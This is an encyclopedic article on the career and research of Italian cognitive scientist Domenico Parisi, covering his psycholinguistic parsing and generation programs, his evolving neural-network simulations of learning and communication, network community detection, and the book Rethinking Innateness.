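# Domenico Parisi: career, research and books

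## From psycholinguistics to neural networks: training and posts in Rome

Domenico Parisi (died July 2021) was an Italian cognitive scientist who worked in Rome at the university and the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's public research body. He began in psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. In the late 1980s he took up neural networks, programs made of simple connected units, and in the 1990s he and his colleagues used them to control simulated creatures and robots that evolved over many generations. He is best known for that work and for two books in English: *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), written with five co-authors, and *Future Robots* (2014). Bibliographic databases sometimes merge him with a sociologist of the same name who studies residential segregation.

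### Training and posts

Parisi took a first degree in philosophy at the University of Rome, a master's in psychology at the University of Illinois at Urbana and a doctorate in psychology back in Rome. He also taught for a period at the University of California, Berkeley. Aarhus University's conference profile, *Domenico Parisi*, lists the degrees and the teaching but gives no years for them.

Parisi was elected to Academia Europaea in 1990. According to its membership entry, *Domenico Parisi*, he held the chair of psycholinguistics at the University of Rome from 1972 to 1986 and directed the CNR's Institute of Psychology from 1987 to 1995. He was then professor of cognitive science at Siena (1995–1996) and, from 1997, adjunct professor of the history of psychology at L'Aquila. He was also a research director at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC), the successor to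 the Institute of Psychology. A 1985 conference paper already gives the Institute of Psychology as his address, so he must have belonged to both the university and the CNR for some years.

Psychology was a young subject in Italian universities when Parisi took the chair. The first degree courses opened in Rome and Padua in 1971 (AIPASS, 2022), and by the mid-1970s psychologists were arguing in the *Giornale Italiano di Psicologia* over whether their research mattered to society. Parisi co-signed a contribution to that debate in 1975. His co-signatories included Cristiano Castelfranchi, who became his main partner in the work on language, and Sebastiano Bagnara, who later succeeded him as director of the institute.

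### Language as a cognitive process

Throughout his years as a psycholinguist, Parisi held that language is a cognitive process, the position stated in the title of his 1972 book, *Il linguaggio come processo cognitivo* ("Language as a cognitive process"). In his view, a speaker starts from knowledge that has no linguistic form and turns it into a string of words, and a listener works back from the words to the knowledge. A theory of language therefore has to describe mental operations, and meaning is as large a part of it as syntax. In 1973 he published a grammar, *Elementi di grammatica*, with the psycholinguist Francesco Antinucci.

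Some of the work was close study of ordinary words, and the rest took the form of computer programs. Academia Europaea's *Domenico Parisi* lists a 1980 piece on envy and a 1983 piece on the Italian words for "broken", "out of order", "not working" and "ill", both written with Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli.

The first of these programs dealt with word order. English mostly shows who did what by position, but an Italian speaker can say either *Maria è arrivata* or *È arrivata Maria* for "Maria has arrived". A parser (a program that works out the structure and meaning of a sentence) needs a rule for each variant if it relies on a central list of permitted word orders. In *"Free" Order Languages* (1982), Castelfranchi, Parisi and Stock proposed a parser that stored grammatical knowledge in the dictionary entries of individual words instead, and in 1983 they published a fuller version, WEDNESDAY.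 The entry for *arrivata* holds a piece of meaning, "X arrives", and an instruction to find out who X is. The meaning of *Maria* can fill the place of X. The instruction need not specify which side of the verb X is on, so both orders lead to the same result.

A second program ran the process in the opposite direction, from knowledge to sentence. Parisi and Giorgi, in *GEMS*, a conference paper of 1985, described a system for "Generating and Expressing the Meaning of Sentences". Its knowledge store holds numbered units such as these:

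- C1: X1 BILL
- C2: X1 SEE X2
- C3: X2 MARY

The store does not label anything as a noun, verb or subject. Suppose a user asks the system to say something about X2. A central processor searches the store, finds C2 and looks up a word that can express it, *saw*. The entry for *saw* has two open places, the one who sees and the one seen, and an instruction to fill each. The first instruction leads to C1 and the word *Bill*. *Bill* has no open places, and like every noun it carries a marker that sends the system back to the word that called it. The second instruction leads to C3 and *Mary*, and then back to *saw*. The marker on *saw* then starts a search for units about the event C2 itself, which would yield an adverb. The search finds no such units, and there is no earlier word to return to, so the meaning of *Bill saw Mary* is complete. Because one unit can serve as an argument of another,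 the same steps also build *Bill thinks that Mary left*.

Parisi and Giorgi listed several limits of GEMS. It could generate sentences only about an entity that someone had pointed out, it produced no pronouns, and it selected content at random when there was more than one option. The implemented version, which ran at the University of Genoa, handled Italian sentences of one clause. A person also had to write every entry, marker and instruction by hand, a limit the paper does not discuss. Three years later, this had become Parisi's main complaint about such programs.

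### The turn to neural networks

Parisi moved from symbolic programs to neural networks between 1985 and 1988. His page in a computer-science author database lists symbolic language programs up to GEMS, then nothing until "One trial learning of stimulus sequences in a connectionist network", published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 1988. The database leaves out his Italian books and journal articles, so he may have started on networks somewhat earlier.

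A neural network is a set of units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. A unit adds up the activation that reaches it and switches on if the total is high enough. A simple creature might have two sensors, one that takes the value 1 when there is food on the left and another that takes the value 1 when there is food on the right. Both connect to a single unit that makes the creature turn left. If the weight from the left sensor is 0.2, the weight from the right sensor is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the unit stays off when food is on the left, because it receives only 0.2. When food is on the right it receives 0.7, and the creature turns left, away from the food.

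A learning procedure can fix this without anyone writing a rule. It compares the unit's response with the correct one and changes the weight of whichever sensor was active, say by 0.4. The left weight rises to 0.6 and the right weight falls to 0.3, so the creature now turns left only when the food is on the left. Everything it has learned is stored in these two weights. Working models have more units, often with a layer between sensors and movements, but they learn in the same general way. Connectionism is the study of mind and behaviour using such networks instead of explicit symbols and rules.

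A genetic algorithm can find good weights without anyone supplying the right response. The researcher creates a population of perhaps a hundred creatures with random weights, lets each move about for a set time and counts the food it collects. The most successful leave copies with small random changes in the weights, and the rest leave none. A creature with weights of 0.2 and 0.7 would do badly and leave no copies, while one with 0.6 and 0.3 would spread. Parisi's first papers in the same database on evolving networks date from 1992.

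In June 1988, Parisi gave his reasons for the change in an interview with l'Unità (1988), the newspaper of the Italian Communist Party. He said that engineers and computer scientists had built artificial intelligence (AI) with the skills they already had, and that many of them did not care whether a machine understood sentences the way people do, as long as it understood them. Parisi disagreed, and thought parts of the field were moving slowly because they were not "anthropomorphic" enough. In a classical system, all the intelligence is in a program that a person writes once and for all, so in a month the system will be able to do only what it can do today. He attributed to this the system's trouble with things that people do easily, such as interpreting a fact in its context or carrying on when a problem does not fit. These abilities seemed to him easier to reproduce with a connectionist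 system, which learns to behave intelligently.

At the time of the interview, Parisi was partway through his move to neural networks. The only working system he described was a language program with a vocabulary, an encyclopedia and a syntax, part of the line of research he had set out with Castelfranchi in *La macchina e il linguaggio*. The electronics company Selenia was testing it for querying a database in ordinary Italian, and Olivetti's laboratory in Turin was using it to improve a speech recogniser. His example of learning also seems to come from this program. He said it used to stop at an unknown word, but now understood the sentence anyway and learned something about the word from its context. If so, the distinction between programs that learn and programs that do not was less sharp than he made it, and in mid-1988 the case for networks rested more on promise than on results. He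 set out the new approach at length in the book *Intervista sulle reti neurali* (1989).

Parisi kept his belief in computer models when he turned to neural networks. He told l'Unità that psychology, after a hundred years, still lacked rigorous enough models, and that turning a model into a program fixes this because a computer cannot run a vague theory. He also said that it gave a much clearer test of whether a theory is valid, which is too strong. A program that runs shows that a theory is explicit, but it doesn't show that people work the same way. GEMS was explicit too, and Parisi soon gave up that way of modelling the mind.

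The move was also part of a wider shift. In the same newspaper, Poggio (1991), a vision researcher at MIT, reported that critics accused artificial intelligence of producing neither a great industry nor an explanation of the mind, and that neural networks were the new fashion. He added that people often presented them as a profoundly different approach to largely the same problems.

Long after the change was complete, Parisi (2003) argued the case more fully in *Perché la psicologia dell'apprendimento serve così poco alla scuola?*, an article on why the psychology of learning is of so little use to schools. He blamed cognitivism, the approach that treats the mind as a system of symbols and rules like a computer's. He argued that cognitivism had neglected learning, partly because computers are poor at it and so offered psychologists few tools for studying it, and partly because of the influence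 of the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom language is largely innate and a child's experience adds little of interest. Neural networks put learning back at the centre and take the brain as their model instead of the computer. Computers are still used to run the simulations, which serve as virtual laboratories where researchers can change the conditions and observe the results. Parisi called neural networks very simplified models of learning that still belonged to basic research, and he thought that most of the work of helping schools remained to be done.

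By then he had also decided that networks alone were not enough. Reviewing Parisi's book *Mente* (1999), the philosopher Achille Varzi explained why (Varzi, in *Storie di macchine*). An organism's behaviour depends on its nervous system, but also on the rest of its body, its DNA and its environment, which for some species includes culture and technology. A network simulates only the nervous system. This is why Parisi was interested in artificial life, the study of living things by building simulated or physical systems that evolve, develop and behave. Varzi saw this as an attempt to overcome a dualism of mind and body. Comparing the mind to a computer had strengthened that dualism by allowing psychologists to study the mind as software and ignore the machine. Varzi also saw a risk of crude reductionism, and noted that Parisi himself warned of it.

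### The research group and the institutions

It is unclear when the group that carried out this programme began. According to ISTC-CNR's *Laboratory of Autonomous Robotics and Artificial Life*, Parisi founded the laboratory in 1985 and Stefano Nolfi has coordinated it since 1994. The 1985 date is questionable because GEMS, published that year, gives Parisi's department as "Cognitive Processes and Artificial Intelligence". Either the group began in 1985 and took up artificial life only later, or the date is too early. The first explanation fits the publications better, as they cover networks from 1988 and evolution from 1992.

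Nolfi became one of the founders of evolutionary robotics, which uses genetic algorithms to develop robots' control systems. Swarm-bots' *CNR-IP* lists him, Parisi, Gianluca Baldassarre and Raffaele Calabretta as staff of the CNR team in a European robotics project that ran from October 2001 to March 2005. Baldassarre founded his own group at the institute in 2006, and ISTC-CNR's *LOCEN in brief* traces that group's interest in evolution, bodies and environments to its members' earlier work with Parisi and Nolfi.

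According to ISTC-CNR's *ISTC History*, the institute as a whole made the same move under Parisi and then Bagnara, from artificial intelligence and the computational study of language to neural networks, artificial life and robotics. ISTC-CNR also counts sign languages and the comparative study of primates among the fields it helped to develop. In 2001 CNR's governing council completed a reorganisation that merged the Institute of Psychology with an institute of phonetics and dialectology in Padua to form ISTC (CNR, 2001).

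Paglieri (2022), in *Tracce domenicali. L'eredità istituzionale di Domenico Parisi nelle scienze cognitive italiane*, gives Parisi a key role in starting and shaping the institute, the Italian Association of Cognitive Sciences and the journal *Sistemi Intelligenti*. The association, which brings together researchers on natural and artificial minds, held its first joint panel with the Italian artificial intelligence association in 2017, according to Lieto and Paglieri's *Il Ruolo delle Scienze Cognitive nell'Intelligenza Artificiale del Futuro*. *Sistemi Intelligenti* publishes one volume a year and reached volume 14 in 2002 and volume 34 in 2022, which dates its first volume to 1989, soon after Parisi turned to neural networks. He directed the journal in the early 2000s and often wrote for it about the meaning of words, economics, schools and whether a science of the mind can do without philosophy.

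In 2022, *Sistemi Intelligenti* published memorial articles about Parisi by his colleagues and heirs. In *Domenico*, Borghi (2022) told the story of their friendship largely through emails on science and politics, and thanked him for teaching her by example to think and write clearly and to take a definite position. In *Domenico Parisi, il cerchio e altre figure geometriche*, Gigliotta (2022) remembered the whiteboard in Parisi's office at ISTC, which he had covered with geometric figures, most of them circles that could represent a neuron, an agent or a whole environment.

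## Evolving neural networks that learn, communicate and form societies

### Networks with a body and an environment

From about 1990, Parisi and his colleagues worked with ecological neural networks. An ecological network controls a body in an environment, so its outputs affect its next inputs. If a creature turns left, food that was on its left is now in front of it. If it only turns on the spot, it never gets close to the food and can't learn what happens there. Researchers often train neural networks on a fixed list of inputs and correct outputs instead, and then the network's answer to one example has no effect on which example comes next.

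For Parisi, this difference helped explain what learning is for and what organisms learn from. In *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, Nolfi and Parisi (1996) called evolution the primary adaptive process and argued that any study of learning as adaptation has to take it into account. They also wanted to study learning in artificial organisms that live in a physical environment. In nature, no teacher supplies correct answers, but an organism can predict what it will sense after its next move, and what it then senses shows how wrong the prediction was.

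### Evolving to find food, learning to predict

In *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1994), Nolfi, Elman and Parisi used this kind of prediction to ask whether learning one task during life could help a population evolve to do another. Their creatures evolved to find food, but during their lives they learned only to predict where the food would be.

Each creature lives on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with ten pieces of food and eats a piece by stepping on its cell. Its life lasts 5,000 actions, and its fitness is the amount of food it eats. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, describe what happens at each step:

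1. The network receives the angle and distance of the nearest food, together with the action it has already planned: turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still.
2. Through seven hidden units (the layer between inputs and outputs), it produces its next planned action and a prediction of the food's angle and distance after the current one.
3. The creature carries out the current action and senses where the nearest food now is.
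4. A learning procedure called backpropagation compares the prediction with the new reading and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Learning changes the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and from the hidden units to the prediction, but not those from the hidden units to the action. Prediction and action share the hidden units, so learning to predict also changes how the creature moves.

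Each generation has 100 creatures. The 20 that have eaten the most leave five copies each, and in each copy five randomly chosen weights change by a random amount. The copies start from the weights their parent had at birth, so no creature inherits what its parent learned. Learning can affect the next generation only by changing how much food the parent finds, and so whether it reproduces.

Over ten runs, populations that learned to predict ate more on average than populations that did not, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25. The best individuals, however, were no better with learning than without it. After the first generations, the learners also became better at finding food during their lives, though they lost some of this gain towards the end. Later generations learned to predict better than the first generation had from the same experience, although they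 predicted no better at birth.

### Why did learning help?

An earlier model, by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in 1987, had shown how learning can guide evolution when both serve the same goal. Their networks had 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million combinations was useful. Evolution alone could find it only by luck. Hinton and Nowlan then left some connections open for each network to set by trial and error during its life. A network born with many correct connections had few left to guess, so it found the right combination early and had more offspring. Over generations, genes came to fix much of what networks had first learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who suggested it in 1896.

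That explanation does not cover the 1994 experiment, where the creatures learned a different task from the one that determined who reproduced. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi proposed "dynamic correlation" instead. Every possible set of weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with one surface above it whose height is the food a creature finds and another whose height is its skill at prediction. Learning moves a creature uphill on the prediction surface. Two creatures may find equally little food at birth, but if learning also moves one of them uphill on the food surface, that one will eat more over its life and leave more copies. Selection therefore favours weights from which learning to predict happens to improve feeding. The group had also obtained the effect with learning tasks that had no evident connection to food, so the effect probably does not depend on prediction being useful for finding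 food.

Inman Harvey of the University of Sussex offered a simpler explanation in *Relearning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1996) and developed it in an article the following year. Selection in the simulation is so strong that, without mutation, one creature's descendants could take over the population in as few as three generations. The population therefore consists mostly of copies of one good network with a few weights altered by mutation. Harvey argued that learning almost any task tends to move those weights part of the way back to their original values.

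His argument is geometrical. Call the good set of weights A, the mutated set B and the set that learning leads towards C. If the mutation is m, so that B = A + m, a small step from B straight towards C brings the weights closer to A whenever

m · (C − A) < |m|²

The left side is large only if the mutation points towards C. With many weights, a random mutation is usually almost at right angles to any given direction, so the left side is close to zero and the condition nearly always holds. If C is twice as far from A as B is, the step helps in two-thirds of cases with two weights and in almost all cases with fifty. The benefit is temporary, because further learning moves the weights away from A again.

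Harvey had evidence that such an effect exists. With James Stone, he trained networks on one task, randomly disturbed their weights, and then trained them on an unrelated task. Performance on the first task partly recovered. He also evolved lists of 50 numbers towards one target while "learning" moved each list slightly towards a different target. Average fitness rose, much as in the 1994 experiment, although the lists had no bodies, food or hidden units.

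Nolfi tested whether relearning was the whole explanation. If it was, learning to predict should also have helped mutated creatures whose ancestors never learned, but it made them significantly worse at finding food. He concluded, in *How learning and evolution interact* (1999), that only an interaction between learning and evolution could explain the original result. On his account, the population settles to one side of A, so that learning carries each creature towards A and keeps it close by for most of its life.

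Carse and Oreland (2000), in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 20 times for 50 generations, with and without learning. They confirmed that learning raised average fitness and left the best fitness unchanged. They then took the best creature from the end of each run and measured how much food it ate under different conditions:

| Creature tested | Without learning | Learning to predict |
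|---|---|---|
| Evolved without learning | 674 | 242 |
| The same, after new mutations | 351 | 192 |
| Evolved with learning | 490 | 646 |
| The same, after new mutations | 315 | 406 |

The second row counts against Harvey's explanation, because learning should have repaired some of the damage in the mutated creatures but instead lowered their score from 351 to 192. The test can't exclude a brief recovery early in life, but that would not explain a higher total. The third row supports dynamic correlation, because creatures that evolved with learning did better when they learned.

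Dynamic correlation still did not explain the higher average. Carse and Oreland found that the parents chosen to reproduce were equally fit in populations with and without learning. The advantage appeared only after mutation, which lowered the fitness of the best non-learners by 323 units of food and that of the best learners by 240. Learning had made offspring less vulnerable to mutation but had not led evolution to better creatures.

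They traced this tentatively to a detail of the programming. The two action outputs vary continuously between 0 and 1, but the simulation rounds each to 0 or 1 before the creature moves. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 mean "turn left", while 0.49 and 0.51 mean "turn right", so a tiny change in the weights can reverse a creature's behaviour. Learning constantly changes the weights, so a creature whose outputs are close to 0.5 will start making mistakes and leave fewer copies. The survivors have outputs further from 0.5, which also helps them withstand mutation. Measurements fitted this account. Creatures that evolved with learning had outputs further from the threshold, and those with outputs closer to it lost more from mutation. Carse (2000) also set out the explanation in *Adaptive Behavior*.

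This third explanation is closer to Parisi's thinking than it may seem. In 1996 he and Nolfi wrote that learning allows evolution "to look into the future", because a creature that learns tries out weights near the ones it was born with, and its mutated offspring will have weights near those too. Carse and Oreland's results fit that idea well. They also suggest that the higher average may depend on the rounding, and might shrink or disappear in creatures with graded movements. Nolfi's claim that only the original explanation could work was therefore too strong.

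### Later work on learning and evolution

Later studies have clarified when learning helps evolution, but none settles the argument about the 1994 result. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007), Stone, Harvey's former co-author, called Harvey's critique "cogent" but found a case where the relation between tasks clearly mattered. His networks needed 20 associations but learned only ten during life. Because all the associations shared the same weights, learning one half could improve the other. Error on the half they never practised fell almost to zero in about 30 generations. When Stone arranged the inputs so that the halves could not affect each other, error was still appreciable after 60 generations. Evolution also slowed when he changed the learned half at random in every generation, so learning alone could not explain the result. However, selection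 in Stone's experiment also rewarded performance on the learned half, whereas selection in the 1994 experiment did not reward prediction.

Paolo Pagliuca, of the institute where Parisi had worked, wrote that researchers still had no common view after more than three decades. In *Learning and evolution* (2023), he combined selection with a simple trial-and-error search on two standard engineering problems. In designing a logic circuit, the combination found perfect solutions with about a tenth as many evaluations as evolution alone. In balancing two poles on a cart, it had a clear advantage only when he added noise. However, individuals passed on what they had learned, and he selected them for the same task they learned, so his results do not bear directly on the dispute.

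The nearest recent parallel is to the other half of the 1994 findings, the inherited readiness to learn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) selected networks by their performance after a short period of learning but passed on only the weights from before it. After 4,000 generations, the networks started out no better at the task but mastered it in 148 rounds of training instead of 1,597. Here too, learning and selection had the same goal. The journal assessed the evidence as incomplete, and a reviewer pointed out that earlier researchers had evolved networks without passing on learned weights. Another recent study, *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), evolves some layers of a network and trains others during life, but warns that this division alone does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

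### A language that helps only the hearer

Parisi returned to language with Angelo Cangelosi, who worked at Plymouth and at the Rome institute. Parisi and his colleagues had written the words and grammar in his earlier programs by hand. In *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks* (1998), Cangelosi and Parisi started with creatures that had no shared signals and tested whether any would evolve.

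The creatures live on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. They gain 10 units of energy for eating an edible one and lose 11 for a poisonous one. A creature can always sense the direction of the nearest mushroom, but it perceives the mushroom's features, a string of ten 0s and 1s, only when it is in a neighbouring cell. Its network has 14 inputs, five hidden units and five outputs. Two outputs control movement and three produce a signal, which gives eight possible signals. As in the 1994 experiment, the best 20 of 100 creatures leave five mutated copies each. The creatures do not learn during their lives, and the simulation runs for 1,000 generations.

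Cangelosi and Parisi compared three populations, with five runs of each. The first had no signals, so its members had to walk up to every mushroom to find out what it was. In the second, the researchers supplied one correct signal for edible mushrooms and another for poisonous ones. In the third, another creature picked at random from the population saw the mushroom's features and produced a signal, which went into the foraging creature's network whether or not it was useful. Average energy reached a little over 150 units without language and more than 250 in both populations with it. In one run of the third population, most creatures came to use the signal 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones, while creatures in other runs came to use different pairs.

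Cangelosi and Parisi acknowledged that this "language" was closer to animal communication than to human language, since it had two words, no syntax and a purely genetic basis. Even so, it is puzzling that good speakers should evolve, because a correct signal benefits the hearer but not the speaker. They argued that good signalling is a by-product of how the creatures perceive mushrooms. To feed itself, a creature has to develop similar activity in its hidden units for all edible mushrooms and different activity for poisonous ones. The same hidden units drive the signal, so the signals tend to fall into two groups as well.

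This explains how useful signals could begin, but not what would keep them useful. A mutation that spoils a creature's signals doesn't harm its own feeding, and may even help it by misleading competitors. Parisi and Marco Mirolli returned to this problem in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*. They replaced the grid with a corridor of 11 cells, with the creature at one end and a mushroom at the other. Eating an edible mushroom adds 30 units, eating a poisonous one takes away 5, and each step takes away 1. Over its life a creature meets 210 mushrooms of each kind. If it walks the ten steps to every edible mushroom and never approaches a poisonous one, it gets the highest possible score, 210 × 30 − 210 × 10 = 4,200. Without signals it also has to walk nine steps to inspect each poisonous mushroom, which uses 1,890 units and limits it to 55% of the maximum.

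When the speakers were unrelated to the hearers, no stable language emerged in any of ten runs. Fitness settled at about 55%, and the signals gradually improved while nobody relied on them. Once hearers began to use them, fitness rose quickly. Bad speakers then had an advantage over good ones and spread, which made the signals misleading. Fitness fell until the creatures learned to ignore the signals, and the cycle began again. Mirolli and Parisi still used the by-product explanation for the phase in which signals improve, adding that the population also becomes genetically more alike, but the result shows that the 1998 answer was incomplete.

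They described three conditions in which such a language can last:

- The speaker and hearer are close relatives, so that genes for good speaking benefit through the hearer.
- Creatures inherit a readiness to learn from others, and pick up the language by culture instead of inheriting the language itself.
- Creatures also talk to themselves, using a signal to remember what another creature has told them, so that a good speaker benefits from its own signals.

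Kinship between speaker and hearer does not guarantee that a good system of signals will evolve. In a 2003 simulation of a robot arm that Mirolli and Parisi discuss, one evolved in only seven of ten runs, even though the speaker was always the hearer's parent and the networks could already do the task.

### From creatures to societies

Federico Cecconi, who had worked with Parisi on evolving networks since the early 1990s, became his main partner in research on societies. In 2003 they and Francesco Natale published a spatial simulation of cultural change, in which neighbouring communities become more alike by adopting each other's traits, while each culture also changes from within. Parisi and Cecconi then published a book on economic goods, *La società dei beni* ("The society of goods", 2005).

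They also worked with three physicists in Rome on the more abstract problem of finding communities in a network of people, web pages or molecules. In *Defining and identifying communities in networks* (2004), Radicchi, Castellano, Cecconi, Loreto and Parisi began with a weakness in existing methods. The standard algorithm, by Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, repeatedly removes the link that carries the largest number of shortest paths between pairs of nodes, which splits the network into smaller and smaller groups until every node is alone. It does this even in a random network with no communities, so researchers have to decide for themselves which groups are real.

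Radicchi and colleagues therefore proposed two definitions. A group is a community in the strong sense if every member has more links inside the group than outside it. It is a community in the weak sense if the sum of its members' inside links is greater than the sum of their outside links. Suppose four people all know one another, so that each has three links inside the group. Three of them also have one outside link each, and the fourth has four. This group is a community only in the weak sense, because the fourth person has more links outside than inside, but the members' inside links add up to 12 and their outside links to 7. The algorithm accepts a split only if at least two of the resulting groups meet the chosen definition, and with this rule it correctly finds no communities in a random network.

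The paper also introduced a faster way to choose which link to cut. Two friends in the same community usually have friends in common, and each common friend forms a triangle with them. A link between communities belongs to few triangles or none. For two nodes with k₁ and k₂ links that share z triangles, the score is

(z + 1) / min(k₁ − 1, k₂ − 1)

and the algorithm cuts the link with the lowest score. If the nodes have four and five links, the score is 1 with two common friends and 1/3 with none. The calculation needs only the surroundings of each link, while the Girvan–Newman method has to examine paths across the whole network and becomes impractical above about 10,000 nodes. On artificial networks with four known groups, the new method was as accurate as the old one under the strong definition, and Radicchi and colleagues could apply it to a network of scientific collaborations too large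 for the Girvan–Newman method.

*Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* points out that the union of any two communities is also a community under either definition. Two groups of friends who have never met each other would together count as one community. A researcher can use the definitions to test whether a proposed group is closely knit compared with its surroundings, but can't use them to determine where one community ends and the next begins without assuming that communities form a hierarchy, with smaller ones inside larger ones.

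## What "innate" means: the argument of Rethinking Innateness

In the Rome simulations, researchers knew exactly what each creature had inherited because they had a record of its weights at birth. No such record exists for a child, and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of what people know is innate. Parisi addressed that disagreement in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), a book about neural networks and child development. He wrote it with Jeffrey Elman and Elizabeth Bates of the University of California, San Diego; Mark Johnson and Annette Karmiloff-Smith of the Medical Research Council's Cognitive Development Unit in London; and Kim Plunkett of Oxford. Parisi and Elman had worked together on the 1994 experiment with food-seeking creatures.

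The six spent five years on the book. In a review, Ellis (1998) listed their fields as cognitive psychology, connectionism, neurobiology and dynamical-systems theory (the mathematics of change over time). The six wrote that none of them could have produced the book alone, and five of them later called it "a collaborative effort throughout", so there are no grounds for crediting Parisi with particular chapters. Elman (1999) likewise attributed the book's view of language to all six.

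### The nativist case

Nativists hold that people are born with mental equipment for particular subjects, such as language, physical objects or other people's minds. For language, the best-known argument is Noam Chomsky's, from the "poverty of the stimulus". Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, a new entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers it the most powerful argument for nativism and sets it out in steps:

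1. Children acquire a certain piece of knowledge about their language.
2. They hear a certain set of utterances.
3. They have general ways of learning, such as picking up statistical patterns.
4. Those ways of learning, applied to those utterances, could not produce that knowledge, so something innate must contribute.
5. That contribution is specific to language.

Chomsky's standard example is the English question. To turn *The man is tall* into *Is the man tall?*, a speaker moves *is* to the front. A child who heard only short sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first *is*. But that rule would turn *The man who is tall is in the room* into *Is the man who tall is in the room?*, a mistake that children do not make. The correct rule is to move the *is* of the main clause. Chomsky thought that a person could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which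 rule is right. He concluded that children already expect grammatical rules to depend on the structure of a sentence rather than the order of its words.

Nativists don't have to deny that children learn. Marcus, a nativist, writes in *5 myths about learning and innateness* that he knows of nobody who believes in innateness but thinks learning is unimportant.

### Three ways to be innate

Elman and his co-authors accepted that biological inheritance has a major role in behaviour, and they were not empiricists either. They objected that people often call a behaviour innate as if that explained how it develops. They wanted anyone who used the word to specify what the genes contribute, and distinguished three possibilities.

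Take a network that receives a sentence one word at a time and has to predict the next word. After *The boys who the dog chases*, it should expect a plural verb such as *run*, even though the nearest noun is singular. Something innate could help it in any of these ways:

- **Representations** are the fine pattern of connections that holds the knowledge. A network with innate representations would start with weights that already make verbs agree with their subjects.
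- **Architecture** is the structure of the system that learns, including the types of unit, the number of layers and the links between parts. This network might have extra units that copy its previous state, which gives it a memory of earlier words.
- **Timing** is the schedule of development. The network's memory might start short and lengthen as it grows.

*Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998), a chapter by the book's six authors, ranks these by how much information the genes would have to supply. Representations would need the most and timing the least.

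They also distinguished innateness from domain specificity, which means serving only one subject. The distinction mattered in the case of the KE family in London, many of whom had an inherited language disorder. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that the disorder affected regular endings, as in *kissed*, but spared irregular forms such as *went*. Journalists began to write about a gene for grammar. But her past-tense test had used only two regular and two irregular forms. In 1995 Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues published much broader tests. Affected members did worse than their unaffected relatives on 12 of 13 language measures, and did worse with both regular and irregular forms. They also scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and non-verbal IQ and had trouble moving their mouths and tongues. Everyone agreed that the disorder was genetic, but it affected more than grammar.

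### The argument against innate knowledge

*Rethinking Innateness* defines knowledge as the representations that support behaviour, which in a brain depend on particular connections between neurons in the cortex. Innate knowledge of grammar would therefore require genes to lay down those connections before the child had any experience of language. Parisi and his five co-authors thought that some nativists were committed to this claim. The linguist Stephen Crain, for example, held that children innately know certain limits on what sentences can mean, such as that *he* cannot refer to the turtle in *He danced while the Ninja Turtle ate pizza*.

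The next premise is that genes are unlikely to specify cortical connections in such detail. The first of two reasons Bates and colleagues gave was that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, while they put the number of human genes at about a million. Geneticists now count only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which widens the gap. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because genes need not list connections one by one. A simple rule of growth can produce a great many of them. Bates and colleagues replied that genes cannot combine as freely as letters of the alphabet. Innate knowledge might also take up only a small part of the brain, which they granted.

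Their better reason came from studies of developing brains. When researchers redirected signals from the eye to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part developed a map of the visual field. When researchers moved pieces of cortex to a new area, the pieces took on representations appropriate to the input they received there. Children with early left-hemisphere damage that would cause permanent language loss in an adult went on to use language within the normal range. The six concluded that innate representations are rarely, if ever, a tenable explanation of higher mental abilities.

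That leaves architecture and timing to explain why humans acquire language and mice do not. There is good evidence for innate differences of this kind. For example, regions of cortex differ from the start in cell density, and so in what they do best. Children with damage to the left temporal lobe are slower at first to produce words and grammar, but by age seven the difference is no longer detectable. Bates and colleagues suggested that this region usually becomes a centre for language because it starts out good at picking up fine perceptual detail.

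The last step is to explain why the world's grammars resemble one another if no grammar is innate. *Rethinking Innateness* compares them to honeycombs. Bees make hexagonal cells because of the way circles pack together, not because a gene specifies a hexagon. Grammars might be alike because there are only a few good ways to express complicated meanings in a single stream of words. This is the least developed part of the argument. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the book did not sketch how even one known universal of language might arise this way. The honeycomb shows that a regular form can arise without a plan for it, but it does not explain Chomsky's rule for questions.

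### A network that starts small

The book's main demonstration that timing can matter is a simulation that Elman (1993) published three years earlier. He trained a network like the one described above on sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside other clauses, with a verb far from the noun it had to agree with. Like the creatures in the 1994 experiment, the network learned from its prediction errors, and it never received examples labelled as ungrammatical.

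Elman's network failed to learn the grammar when he trained it on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and added complex ones later, but children hear some complex sentences from the start. He therefore returned to the full range and instead limited the network's memory to the last three or four words, then gradually lengthened it. Early in training, the network could learn only from short stretches of language, where agreement is easy to find, and it could build on that knowledge as its memory grew. With this schedule it learned the grammar, which a nativist might have expected to be possible only with innate knowledge.

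In a discussion of the book in the *Journal of Child Language*, Fernand Gobet (1999) pointed out that Rohde and Plaut had failed to reproduce this result with essentially the same type of network, which learned better from full sentences. Plunkett, Elman and Bates replied that the new simulations differed in several ways, such as adding information about meaning, and that some of these differences made the task so easy that starting small brought no benefit. They added that other researchers had found similar benefits. Even on their account, a short early memory helps only under some conditions. Rohde and Plaut's result is less of a problem for the book's wider argument, because their network also learned without innate knowledge of grammar.

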